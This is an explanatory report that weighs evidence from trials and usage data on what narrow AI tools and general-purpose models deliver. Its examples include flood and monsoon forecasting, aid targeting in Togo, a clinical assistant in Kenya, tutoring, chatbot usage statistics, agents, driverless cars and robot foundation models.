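Engineers normally forecast floods by adjusting a model to each river using years of measurements from a gauge. Only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and poorer countries tend to publish fewer records. Almost 90% of the people at risk from floods live in these countries. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework*, a 2021 account of Google's early warning system, explains that the system had the same limitation because Google designed it for large rivers with gauges.

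Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, trained a single neural network on records from 5,680 gauges around the world. For each river, the network receives the past year's weather, a seven-day weather forecast, and a description of the land that drains into the river. It learns from thousands of rivers how different kinds of land turn rain into river flow, so it can estimate the flow of a river that nobody has measured. The researchers tested this by leaving some gauges out of the training and comparing the network's predictions with those gauges' records.

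The researchers compared the network with GloFAS, the leading global flood forecasting system. The network's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day, including for floods of a size expected once in five years. GloFAS had an advantage in the test because engineers had already adjusted it to some of the rivers. By 2023, Google was publishing free forecasts for more than 80 countries.

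A forecast can match the best existing system and still be poor. Nearing and colleagues score forecasts with F1, which combines the share of real floods that a model predicts with the share of predicted floods that happen. A perfect score is 1. For five-year floods, the network averaged 0.46 in the southwest Pacific but only 0.21 in South America. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.21 means the network misses about four floods in five, and about four in five of its alarms are false.

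The network is still good evidence for the supply premise. Developers didn't need a separate tool, or even local river measurements, for each place they served. Other groups are now building on the approach. *AIFL* (2026), from the European weather center that runs GloFAS, treats Google's model as a strong benchmark. It also describes a problem that other researchers still face. Their models are trained on reconstructions of past weather but have to run on forecasts, which contain errors.

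### Forecasting the monsoon

An Indian farmer who plants at the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, while one who waits too long wastes part of the season. The official forecasts were little help in deciding when to plant. One gave the date the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, which is a very poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere. Others covered only the next few days.

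Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that one-day weather forecasts in some poor countries have been worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones. Traditional forecasting needs supercomputers, but AI weather models need far less computing power, and developers have released several for anyone to use.

In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) count a forecast as useful only if it improves on what farmers already know, including whether the rains have started. In one region, historical averages alone gave a 9% chance that the monsoon would begin in the week after June 26, but the chance was 42% if it hadn't begun by then. Beyond about a week ahead, the AI models didn't reliably beat a simple statistical model that made this correction.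 The researchers therefore combined two AI models with the statistical model, and the combination beat the statistical model alone up to four weeks ahead.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted these forecasts every week to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The monsoon reached the mainland eight days early that year and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the dry period.

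### From forecast to harvest

A good forecast helps a farmer only if it arrives in time and the farmer believes it and can act on it. Suppose that floods threaten 1,000 households in different places. Forecasters predict the flooding for 60% of the households, warnings reach 60% of those in time, and half of the households warned move to safety. This protects 180 households. Predicting the flooding for 80% of households instead of 60% would protect another 60, but getting warnings to 90% of those households in time instead of 60% would protect another 90.

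The monsoon program lost value in a similar way. In 7 of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains began before the first message went out. In another five, one message arrived one to three days after the rains began. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of the farmers surveyed changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land. But according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*, the surveys went through farmers' call centers in only two states. They also had no comparison group, so some farmers might have changed their plans anyway.

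A randomized trial in the state of Telangana gives much better evidence about what a forecast is worth. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a monsoon forecast, an offer of insurance, or neither. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains and proved very accurate. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted 22% less land. Those who learned it would come earlier planted 21% more and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop.

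Severe floods made the effect on profits hard to measure. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those who got good news earned about $493 more from farming, while those who got bad news earned about $341 less, although both estimates are imprecise. If these estimates are right, the second group would have earned more by ignoring the forecast. But planting less also reduced their risk, and some of them seem to have put more effort into non-farm businesses. Aitken and colleagues argue that a cautious farmer can reasonably accept lower average profits in return for safety, so profit is a poor test of a forecast.

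Among all the farmers who received the forecast, spending on food rose by 7%, and a broad index of well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations. This gain is small, but it is more than half as large as the gain from a big irrigation scheme, at a fraction of the cost. The average gains in Telangana were much smaller than those described by the University of Chicago, which helped to produce the 2025 forecasts and has written that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' incomes.

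The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) counts the Telangana forecast as AI, but J-PAL credits it only to recent advances in weather modeling. Either way, the trial measured the value of an accurate forecast, and AI makes such forecasts cheaper and more widely available. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026, as Mukherjee (2026) reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*.

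The evidence for flood forecasting is less complete, because nobody has yet shown how many lives Google's forecasts save. Nearing and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that bringing poor countries' warning systems up to rich-country standards would save 23,000 lives a year. But that figure is for complete systems, including people to pass on the warnings, and Google provides mainly the forecast.

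### Finding the poorest people in Togo

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens by mobile phone, but it had no register of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes two programs used to find them. One used satellite images to identify the poorest districts. The other, trained on survey data from a sample of subscribers, estimated how poor each subscriber was from patterns of phone use.

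The main risk was that the tool would wrongly exclude poor people. It did so 4–21% less often than if the government had simply chosen certain areas, which was the realistic alternative. Although it wrongly excluded poor people 9–35% more often than a complete register of households' circumstances would have, it was a good substitute for one in an emergency.

Togo's program avoided much of the loss that affects forecasts, because the people it selected didn't have to interpret a prediction or change their plans. But phone data can't identify people without phones, who are often the poorest, and the method may not work everywhere. The World Bank calls a similar method in Bangladesh "not yet a solution" for identifying poor people.

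### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The best trial of a general-purpose model in a poor country took place at Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes an officer types during a visit. It suggests diagnoses and treatments, and shows a red alert if it finds what looks like a serious mistake. The officer makes the final decision.

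Penda had already tried a simpler system that used decision trees to give reminders for some common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), such systems couldn't handle the wide variety of patients clinicians see every day. The same difficulty held back the old diagnostic tools, and it counts against the supply premise.

That paper, Penda and OpenAI's study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians who used AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial that tested whether patients did better. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the assistant, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days.

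Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. These raw figures are slightly misleading because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the trial didn't show that AI Consult made patients healthier, although it may have helped a little.

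Clinicians with the assistant did write more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. One reason this may not have affected patients' health is that clinicians often disregarded the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but clinicians fully followed it in only 20% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Like the monsoon program, AI Consult seems to have lost much of its value because its predictions often didn't lead to action.

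The trial would also have missed some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have overlooked. A baby sent home with such a defect might seem fine two weeks later. Penda's clinics have regular audits and good records, so a weaker clinic might have more to gain. GPT-4o is well behind the models available in late 2026, although a better model won't help much if clinicians keep ignoring it.

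Cost was not an obstacle. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and clinicians who used it spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics. Salaries, computers and software support would add to the assistant's cost, but Penda already needed most of these.

### Tutors and business advisers

The most encouraging result for general-purpose models comes from Nigeria. In the World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned secondary school students to a six-week after-school program, where they practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, under teachers' guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to other students' scores. The researchers estimate that the overall gains matched one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, which reflects how little students typically learn in those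 schools as well as how much the program helped.

The comparison group didn't get extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra time with a teacher and a computer. It also doesn't show that a narrow tool would have done worse. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year of extra learning, at about $5 per student. Whether a narrow-only boundary would allow Rori depends on whether its developers built it from a general-purpose model, but a narrow tool could plausibly provide mathematics practice.

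The effects of AI business advice are much less predictable. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a five-month trial in which 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs received either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profits. But businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15–20%, while weaker ones did about 8–10% worse.

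Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker entrepreneurs asked about harder problems. The World Bank adds that stronger businesses were better at choosing and applying the advice. A chatbot may offer a struggling shopkeeper five sensible ideas, but she has to work out which one suits her shop and whether she can afford it. Students in Nigeria who started with better grades also gained more. A general-purpose model can therefore widen the gap between people who are good at using it and people who aren't, even when it gives both the same help.

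### Weighing the two kinds of help

Most of the benefits that governments in poor countries have seen from AI so far come from narrow tools. The World Bank says that AI's visible gains in public services are largely due to predictive systems, which forecast events or detect patterns rather than hold conversations. These systems have been in use longer than chatbots, which became widely available only in late 2022. People also need less equipment and literacy to benefit from them. A farmer can use a forecast without a smartphone, but a student who can't read won't learn much from a written chatbot.

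Missing infrastructure is a serious problem for general-purpose models. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. Yet more than half of the leading chatbots' users were in developing countries in 2025, so chatbots are spreading quickly in middle-income countries but have barely reached the poorest. Voice calls could help people who can't read, if the models become good enough at local languages.

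Narrow tools also have trouble with local conditions. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. A British tool for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients became much less accurate when researchers tested it on Vietnamese data. Google's flood model transfers unusually well to new places because rivers everywhere follow the same physics. Patients, crops and clinics vary more, so developers often have to collect new data and find a new way to reach users for each tool. This becomes expensive when there are many small tasks.

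A narrow-only boundary would allow the flood and monsoon forecasts and the system used in Togo, but it would ban AI Consult, the English tutor and the business adviser. Of those three, only the tutor has shown a clear average benefit so far. The boundary could also ban some of the cheap, specialized systems that the World Bank recommends, because developers often make them by adapting larger general-purpose models.

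A no-agents boundary would allow every system described here, since the general-purpose ones only gave advice. That advice is probably most valuable where there is no clinician or teacher, but the trials at Penda and in Nigeria tested AI alongside trained staff. They don't show whether a patient in a village without a clinic would be safe following a chatbot's advice alone.

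## Everyday services that seem to need general-purpose AI

Most people who use AI directly use a general-purpose chatbot, mostly for ordinary tasks like rewording an email or deciding what to cook. Narrow tools can do some of these tasks, and they were translating web pages long before ChatGPT existed. How well the specification premise holds for everyday services depends largely on how predictable people's requests are.

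### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of consumer conversations. Nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

OpenAI has since published monthly figures. A language model sorts a million consumer messages from each month into 23 categories. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, and that work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. Practical guidance is now the most common type of request, at 28.1%, while coding help makes up only 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The figures leave out enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they understate how much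 people use AI for work.

Researchers outside the company have found similar variety. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, volunteers in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year. Health was the most common of 28 subjects in 3.4 million conversations, but accounted for only about one in ten.

A list of only 23 or 28 categories doesn't specify what a tool for each one would have to do. Practical guidance, for example, could mean explaining how to remove a wine stain or how to tell a friend that you can't come to her wedding, and no single measure of success covers both.

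Anthropic counted more finely, by matching conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to a US government list of job tasks. In November 2025 it found over 3,000 different tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that their share had fallen to 19% by February, partly because programmers were moving to other Anthropic products and new users were asking more personal questions. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. But the classifier can only assign tasks already on the government's list, so it can't detect new kinds of request, and the overlap doesn't show that developers could list everything people ask for.

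### Translation, customer service and tutoring

Translation fits the specification premise best. Nobody can list every sentence people will want to translate, but the task is the same for all of them, and developers can train systems on millions of existing human translations. Google Translate launched in 2006, 16 years before ChatGPT. A June report by Anthropic (2026) found that translation was among the kinds of work in which users gave Claude the least room for judgment, because the original text largely determines the answer.

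A general-purpose model can also make a letter to a landlord more polite on request, or explain why a joke doesn't work in German. Losing these abilities would hardly matter to a tourist reading a menu, but it might matter a lot to someone negotiating a contract in a language she barely speaks.

Companies can also predict most of what their customers will ask, since thousands of customers have the same problems with bills, passwords and deliveries. Customers describe these problems in many different ways, but a narrow model can learn to match each description to a fixed list of problems, and ordinary software can then look up the order or issue the refund. Unusual cases can go to a person. The premise that people can handle what narrow tools can't is fairly safe here, because companies already employ people to do this work.

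Many businesses nevertheless use general-purpose models for predictable requests. Anthropic found that automated support for payments and billing was common among the tasks that companies' own software sends to Claude. Anthropic also reported that in September 2025, companies handed over a task with little human input in 77% of this software-based use, compared with about 50% in its chat product. The business share had fallen sharply by February 2026. A company has to write the instructions for an automated task beforehand, so much of this use presumably fits the specification premise, and narrow tools might have handled it nearly as well.

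Tutoring is only partly predictable. Schools publish a curriculum, and a program can mark most mathematics answers. A narrow tutor can also store common mistakes, such as adding the denominators of two fractions, with an explanation for each. It can't do much for a student who asks why anyone would want to add fractions, or who got the answer wrong because she misread a word in the question. None of the tutoring trials described earlier compared a narrow tutor with a general-purpose one, so it isn't clear how much a tutor's inability to handle such cases affects what students learn.

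### Programming, office work and personal assistants

A programmer can usually write tests that the finished program has to pass, so success in programming is often easy to measure. But the people who build the AI can't list every request in advance, because they can't know what software someone will want next year.

A model that can write any program a user describes is already quite general. To write payroll software, it needs to know about overtime and tax deductions, and to write software for a clinic, it needs to know some medicine. A regulator might still count such a model as narrow if a company trained it only on code and technical documents. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Anthropic's chat service in February 2026, so whether these models fall on the narrow or general side of a boundary affects a lot of AI's current use.

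Many office requests are also hard to score, like the manager's plan for next year. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions account for 21.6% of Americans' work requests and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

People also ask about work outside their own occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) suggests that such requests make up 43.5% of the messages that relate to a specific occupation. A small business owner might check a contract in the morning and analyze sales in the afternoon. She is unlikely to buy a specialized legal tool for one contract, even if the tool is excellent.

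Some parts of a job become apparent only when someone tries to automate it. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested agents on the researcher's own work. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack and the organization's website, which normally took about two hours. In February 2026, an agent copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the example still helps explain why people find it hard to specify their own jobs. Few would think to mention footnotes if a developer asked them what publishing an article involves.

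Personal assistants are the hardest everyday service to provide with narrow tools. Before language models, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa worked largely from a list of commands, so they could set a timer but not plan a holiday. A longer list wouldn't have fixed this, because each person combines requests differently. Someone might want to make dinner for six from whatever is in the fridge, with one vegan guest and another who is allergic to nuts, and have it ready before a football match starts. A narrow recipe finder could filter out recipes with nuts, but the cook would have to plan the rest.

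### The cost of variety

Even if developers could list every task, building a tool for each might cost too much. The earlier example had 1,000 equally valuable tasks, but real tasks vary widely in value. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, and the *i*-th most valuable is worth 1,000/*i*. The first is worth 1,000, the second 500 and the last 0.1. If a narrow tool costs 10 to build, developers will build tools only for the first 100 tasks, which are each worth at least 10.

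The first *n* tasks are together worth 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), or about 5,190 for the first 100 tasks and 9,790 for all 10,000. The tasks that get a tool therefore account for about 53% of the value. The other 9,900 tasks are worth about 4,600 in total, but less than 0.5 each on average. A general-purpose model that could do all of them would be worth building for those tasks alone if it cost less than 4,600.

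If a narrow tool costs 1 instead of 10, the first 1,000 tasks each get one, and these tasks account for about 76% of the value. Cutting the cost tenfold therefore raises that share by less than half.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how the value is spread. The table compares the example with two others that have the same total value.

| How value is spread over the tasks | If a tool costs 10 | If a tool costs 1 |
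|---|---|---|
| In proportion to 1/*i*, as above | 100 tools, 53% of value | 1,000 tools, 76% of value |
| In proportion to 1/*i*², so that a few tasks dominate | 24 tools, 98% of value | 77 tools, 99% of value |
| Evenly | No tools | No tools |

When the value is spread evenly, each task is worth slightly less than 1, so even the cheaper tools aren't worth building.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of which row is most realistic. The top ten tasks hold about 30% of the value in the first row and 94% in the second. In Anthropic's data for February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of chat conversations and 33% of the traffic from companies and developers who connect their own software to Claude. Both figures are much closer to the first row, and chat is spread even more thinly than in that row. But a few tasks might account for much more of the value than of the conversations,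 since one conversation that fixes a bank's software could be worth more than thousands about recipes.

### Narrow software written by general-purpose models

Drexler hoped to make narrow tools cheap by automating their development, and general-purpose models can now write specialized software at very little cost. If a tool cost only 0.1, developers in the original example would build one for each of the 10,000 tasks.

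*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides some evidence that this is starting to happen. Stein collected 177,436 "tools" that developers had published for AI agents by February 2026. These tools are software that lets an agent do something specific, such as search a database or send an email, so they aren't narrow AI tools in themselves. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new tool packages published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

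The software doesn't yet cover a wide range of work. Stein could match it to only 2,060 of the 18,796 tasks on the government's list, although many of the others are physical. About two-thirds of the software was for programming and other IT work. Users also strongly preferred general-purpose software, such as programs that let an agent control a web browser, which made up 14% of what developers published but 45% of downloads. An agent that can use a browser can visit any website, so it has less need for a separate program for each one.

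The larger problem, which Drexler's plan also ran into, is that a narrow-only boundary would forbid the models that make this software cheap. A government could license a few companies to write narrow programs with a general-purpose model and let everyone else use only the programs. That would preserve much more of the value, but the general-purpose model would still exist, along with some of the risk that the boundary's supporters want to remove. The licenses couldn't be temporary, because someone would have to keep the programs up to date. Users would also need help finding the right program among thousands, and a chatbot is well suited to that.

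General-purpose models are also getting cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a request that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of everyday requests may have fallen at a different rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of about 5- to 10-fold a year, on benchmarks that included software engineering.

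Falling prices help general-purpose models most with rare tasks. Using an existing general-purpose model for one more kind of request costs little beyond the computing, while a new narrow tool needs its own data, testing and maintenance. *The Price of Progress* attributes part of the fall in prices to more efficient hardware and algorithms, and some of that progress would also benefit narrow tools.

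### Generality without autonomy

Most everyday use of chatbots needs generality but not autonomy. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 study, classifies 49% of messages as "asking" for information or advice, 40% as "doing" a task, and 11% as "expressing" thoughts or feelings. The United Nations University reports that "doing" accounted for 56% of messages at work. IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026) reports that "asking" was still the largest category outside work a year later.

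In these studies, "doing" usually means producing text or code that a person then decides how to use, not acting as an agent. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they had supplied. A no-agents boundary would allow nearly all of this work, but a narrow-only boundary would forbid it unless somebody built a separate tool for each job.

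An agent mainly saves the user's attention. Anthropic compared the blog posts and articles that people produced in its chat and office products with those they produced in Claude Code, which works more independently. The requests were similar, but the median chat or office conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human instruction. The comparison doesn't show whether the posts and articles were equally good.

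Saving attention matters more in longer jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, about a quarter of individual Codex users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. If such a task takes 200 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take 100 minutes. The user still saves more than six hours of work, but she has to keep returning to the screen while the agent runs. Many businesses seem willing to accept a similar arrangement. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in.

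Personal agents are for people who want tasks done without being interrupted. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without a fresh request each time. In December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). This is a big change from the Codex study, in which fewer than 1% of everyday consumers used agentic tools, compared with 17% of people inside companies, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing*. But setting up an account requires no commitment and is weak evidence of how much people benefit.

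Much of what Dots and Muse offer would still be possible if AI agents were ruled out. Planning a trip, for example, requires a general-purpose assistant because it involves flights, visas, the weather and the traveler's health. The assistant could work all of this out, prepare the bookings and wait for the traveler to approve them, which would save most of the effort.

Autonomy adds more when the right moment to act is unpredictable. A seat on a full flight might come free at 3 a.m. and go to whoever books it first. An airline can handle that case with an automatic waiting list, which is narrow software that every boundary would allow. But the waiting list can't also move the hotel booking, reschedule a meeting and tell the traveler's family about the new arrival time. A general agent could do all of this overnight. It might be worth even more to people who struggle to keep up with their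 paperwork, because they may not answer requests for approval either.

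## Factory robots, driverless cars and general-purpose robots

Chatbots can explain physical work, but a person or machine still has to do it. Among these machines, those built for one kind of job are well ahead of general-purpose ones. Factories use millions of robot arms, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. General-purpose robots improved quickly in 2026, but mostly in laboratories and small trials.

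### Why factory robots do one job

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, which brought the number in use to a record 5 million. China installed 59% of the new robots. According to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), about 72% of China's new robots went to just three groups of industries: electronics, cars, and metal and machinery.

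These industries make huge numbers of identical things. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Every frame arrives in the same position, so the arm only has to repeat the movements an engineer programmed and doesn't have to recognize anything.

A robot arm often costs less than the setup it needs. Someone has to fit it with a gripper or a welding torch, build clamps that hold each part in the right place, put up safety barriers, and program and test every movement. When the product changes, the factory can keep the arm but has to redo much of the setup.

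Suppose an arm costs $50,000 and setting it up costs $100,000. A factory that uses it to make 5 million identical brackets pays 3 cents per bracket. A workshop that makes brackets in batches of 500, and spends $10,000 on new clamps and programming for each design, pays $20 per bracket before counting the arm. A human welder may well be cheaper. If a general-purpose robot could learn each new design for $200, that $20 would fall to 40 cents. The same cost of variety makes it uneconomic to build a separate tool for every office task.

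Homes and building sites are also difficult for robots because nobody controls the setting. Manufacturers can arrange a factory around its robots, but people at home move their furniture and buy new pans. On building sites, specialized machines already lay bricks and survey the ground, but each handles only one step of a job whose surroundings change daily.

Not all 5 million robots count as a success for narrow AI. Rivière and Denain left most industrial robots out of their review because the machines follow a script or a human operator. AI becomes useful when the objects a robot handles vary. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that picks goods from shelves and adjusts its grip for a book or a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls for a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of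 the time.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car, like some military drones, is narrow but highly autonomous. It has to handle pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks that its operator can't control. In February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat.

The best evidence on safety is a peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* covers the company's driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had substantially fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians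 and cyclists.

For the human side of the comparison, the researchers started with police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, and matched them to its type of vehicle and road. National averages would mislead because they include trucks and rural highways. The researchers also gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, and raised the human count of injury crashes because people don't report all of them to the police.

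That last step makes Waymo look better, but it can't explain the result. Even if a third of the human crashes in the adjusted figures never happened, the reduction at intersections would fall only from 96% to 94%. The comparison provides much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers kill roughly 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers.

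Waymo is good evidence that a narrow system can do a difficult and valuable job in the open world, but it offers less support for the supply premise. Google began the project in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, and the work has cost billions of dollars. Investors will pay that much for driving because the market is enormous, but they wouldn't for a machine that cleans gutters.

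Waymo's newer software is also less narrow than its older software. In 2024, its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The company has since said it used Gemini to train a part of its driving system that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A strict narrow-only boundary would exclude that component. Waymo was running driverless taxis before it added the component, so the boundary wouldn't rule them out, but it might make the cars worse at handling surprises.

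### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model replaces much of the programming with learning. The best-known kind, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into motor commands.

Developers typically start with a model already trained on a large collection of images and text, so it connects the words "watering can" with what one looks like. They then train it on demonstrations. As an expert explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a person remotely operates the robot through the same task hundreds of times. The model learns which movements the person made in response to what the cameras showed.

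The developers train the model on demonstrations of many tasks, often on several kinds of robot, so that what it learns from one can help with another. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a version of Google DeepMind's model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. For longer jobs, a second model divides the work into steps, passes each step to the first model, and checks whether it succeeded.

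This broad training seems to help even with single tasks. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison of a broadly trained model, fine-tuned for the tasks, with specialist models each trained on only one. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task. So the claim that specialists beat generalists looks weak for robots that learn. But most robots now in commercial use do simpler jobs that purpose-built systems already do well.

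### Results from a car factory

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced the results of a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

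A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid robot but low for a factory. If the robot tries to pick 1,000 brackets in a shift, it fails 40 times. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, the fixes take 80 minutes, not counting the time spent noticing the failures. At 99.9%, there would be one failure per shift. DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the robot was cheaper than a worker or a conventional machine.

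The robot also needed several weeks of extra training for the job. That is probably quicker than designing a special machine, but the 96% therefore measures how well a general-purpose model performs after specialized training rather than how well it does unfamiliar work. DeepMind's laboratory scores for other tasks vary widely. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model served pastries with tongs every time and closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52% and folded trousers in 40%. The previous baseline model scored zero on the last three tasks, so progress is fast.

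Human-shaped hands are part of the difficulty. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model DeepMind released in July succeeded in 74–90% of attempts with simple two-fingered grippers, depending on the type of task. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 32–44% of attempts on most of the tasks reported, although it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time. The tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a factory that needs only a gripper has little reason to buy a five-fingered hand.

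### Results in unfamiliar places

A useful household robot has to work in a home it has never seen. The robotics company Sunday tested its robot, Memo, on folding laundry in such homes without any extra training. humanoid.guide reports that Memo succeeded 99.1% of the time with nine types of garment and took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per fold. At that speed, 30 garments would take over an hour, though this hardly matters if the owner is out. However, Sunday ran the test itself, and the test covered only folding, so it doesn't show whether Memo can do other chores, such as washing dishes.

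Rivière and Denain don't sell robots, so their review is a useful check on such claims. In February 2026 they judged laundry folding and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real use. They accepted that models from another company, Physical Intelligence, worked in unfamiliar homes, but found almost no evidence that robots could cook, clean a kitchen or take out the rubbish in homes new to them.

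Errors also build up over a long job. Apple researchers tested a humanoid in six real places it hadn't mapped. It succeeded in 91% of 360 trials of single tasks but only 70% of trials that combined several, according to 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026). This drop is about what we would expect, since three steps that each work 91% of the time all work in about 75% of attempts. A robot that needs 20 such steps to clean a kitchen would succeed only 15% of the time unless it could notice and correct its errors.

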